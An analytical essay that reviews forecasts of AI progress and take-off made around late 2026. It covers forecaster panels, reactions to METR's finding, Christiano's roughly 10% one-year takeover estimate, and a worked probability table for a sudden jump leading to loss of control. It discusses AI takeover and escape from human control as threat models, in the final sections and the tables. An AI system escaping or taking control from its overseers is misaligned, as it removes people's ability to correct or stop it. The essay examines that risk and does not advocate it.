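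By the middle of 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did on at least one question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

Two other results from this panel are easy to mistake for take-off estimates. The first is a figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the *panellists* would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this was not a probability of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report. The second is the 62% in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which is the median expert's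 estimate of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Such an event could happen without any take-off.

### What changed in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled led several forecasters to revise their estimates within two weeks. The AI Futures Project made the clearest change. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

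Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in one company's data could affect nearly all of them. So large a speed-up was also unlikely under their own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of it happening by November below 4%. The model may have been wrong, as they assume, but METR's estimate could also be too high.

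The group had already brought its forecasts forward that year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier again. Mowshowitz complains that many people should have updated their views months earlier, because AI companies had been describing much the same acceleration. Todd's review of recent forecasts found that events company leaders expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months, which gives a rough correction for their predictions.

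In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2027 from 15% to 50%, and of the chance of an explosion after that from 50% to 60%. The chance of both rises from 7.5% to 30%. If only the first estimate had changed, it would still have risen to 25%. Much of the alarm in November was therefore about how soon AI research will be automated, and less about whether an explosion will follow.

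Christiano's warning drew the most attention, partly because he had long been the best-known defender of a gradual take-off and had recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel interviewed him for a podcast on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said there was now a "pretty severe risk" of an AI takeover even within six to 12 months. He thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down.

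The 10% can't simply be divided by the one in three, because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10% allows for one. The figures still show that he treats superintelligence and takeover as separate events, even though he thinks a rapid intelligence explosion would quite likely produce AI that people can't control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also attributes to him a 50% chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate isn't limited to one year.

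Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. A week before the podcast, he had called takeover a high risk within three years. Both kinds of evidence are mostly about how soon AI will be able to do AI research, and neither measures how an AI would behave once people could no longer stop it.

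Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, again assuming no slowdown. Cotra shows that extrapolating the acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, but calls this naive.

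Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still sceptical three weeks after METR's report, when he spoke with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to show that the feedback loop could continue through such a large improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam within about a year. Both agreed that even Erdil's estimate was high enough to need a serious plan.

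| Who and when | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2025 | Progress three times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | Specialists 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Forethought, August 2025 | More than 3 years of progress in under a year | After full automation | About 60% |
| Forethought, August 2025 | More than 10 years of progress in under a year | After full automation | About 20% |
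| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Acceleration sustains itself without more chips or people | No date | 49% of simulations |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028, with no slowdown | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, with no slowdown | About one in three |
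| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover by any route | Within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Software-only explosion | Within 3 years | 10% to 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Software-only explosion | Within 3 years | Over 50% |

Most rows are about rapid acceleration or when a certain kind of AI will exist. Erdil's event is fast enough to count as a hard take-off, since it would take only months. Christiano's takeover estimate covers loss of control by any route. No row gives a probability for the central event in the classic story, a jump within weeks inside one group.

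### Putting numbers on the three events

There is no published figure for the jump, so the best anyone can do is multiply rough guesses and see how much the result depends on them. The table covers the three years to the end of 2029 and assumes no deliberate slowdown.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several years' progress in about one year | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| If so, a jump within weeks inside one group | 5% | 10% | 20% |
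| If so, loss of control | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |

The middle figure of 40% for rapid acceleration is Forethought's 60% multiplied by a two-thirds chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2029. The two-thirds is a compromise between the forecasts of Kokotajlo, who expects full automation in 2027, and Erdil, who expects it in about 2040.

A jump within weeks is much less likely, because there would be no time for a large training run and the group would have to get well ahead of close rivals. The 10% estimate allows for a new kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects, or for unexpectedly large gains after training. Someone who finds Byrnes's argument convincing should put the probability well above 20%.

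If such a jump happened, today's checks would be too slow. But the AI might have no goals that its makers would reject, and people might still be able to switch it off. A 50% chance of losing control seems reasonable, though this figure has the least evidence behind it.

The classic story has a probability of about 2% in the middle column, and the estimates in the outer columns differ by a factor of nearly 30. These figures should all be lower if the AI must also physically escape from the laboratory, because an AI could take control without leaving.

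Losing control of AI could be much more likely than the classic story, because it could also happen without a sudden jump. The middle column gives a 36% chance of rapid acceleration without such a jump. People would then have months or more to respond, so suppose the chance of losing control is 10% instead of 50%. This slower route would still add 3.6 percentage points to the overall chance of losing control, nearly twice as much as the classic story.
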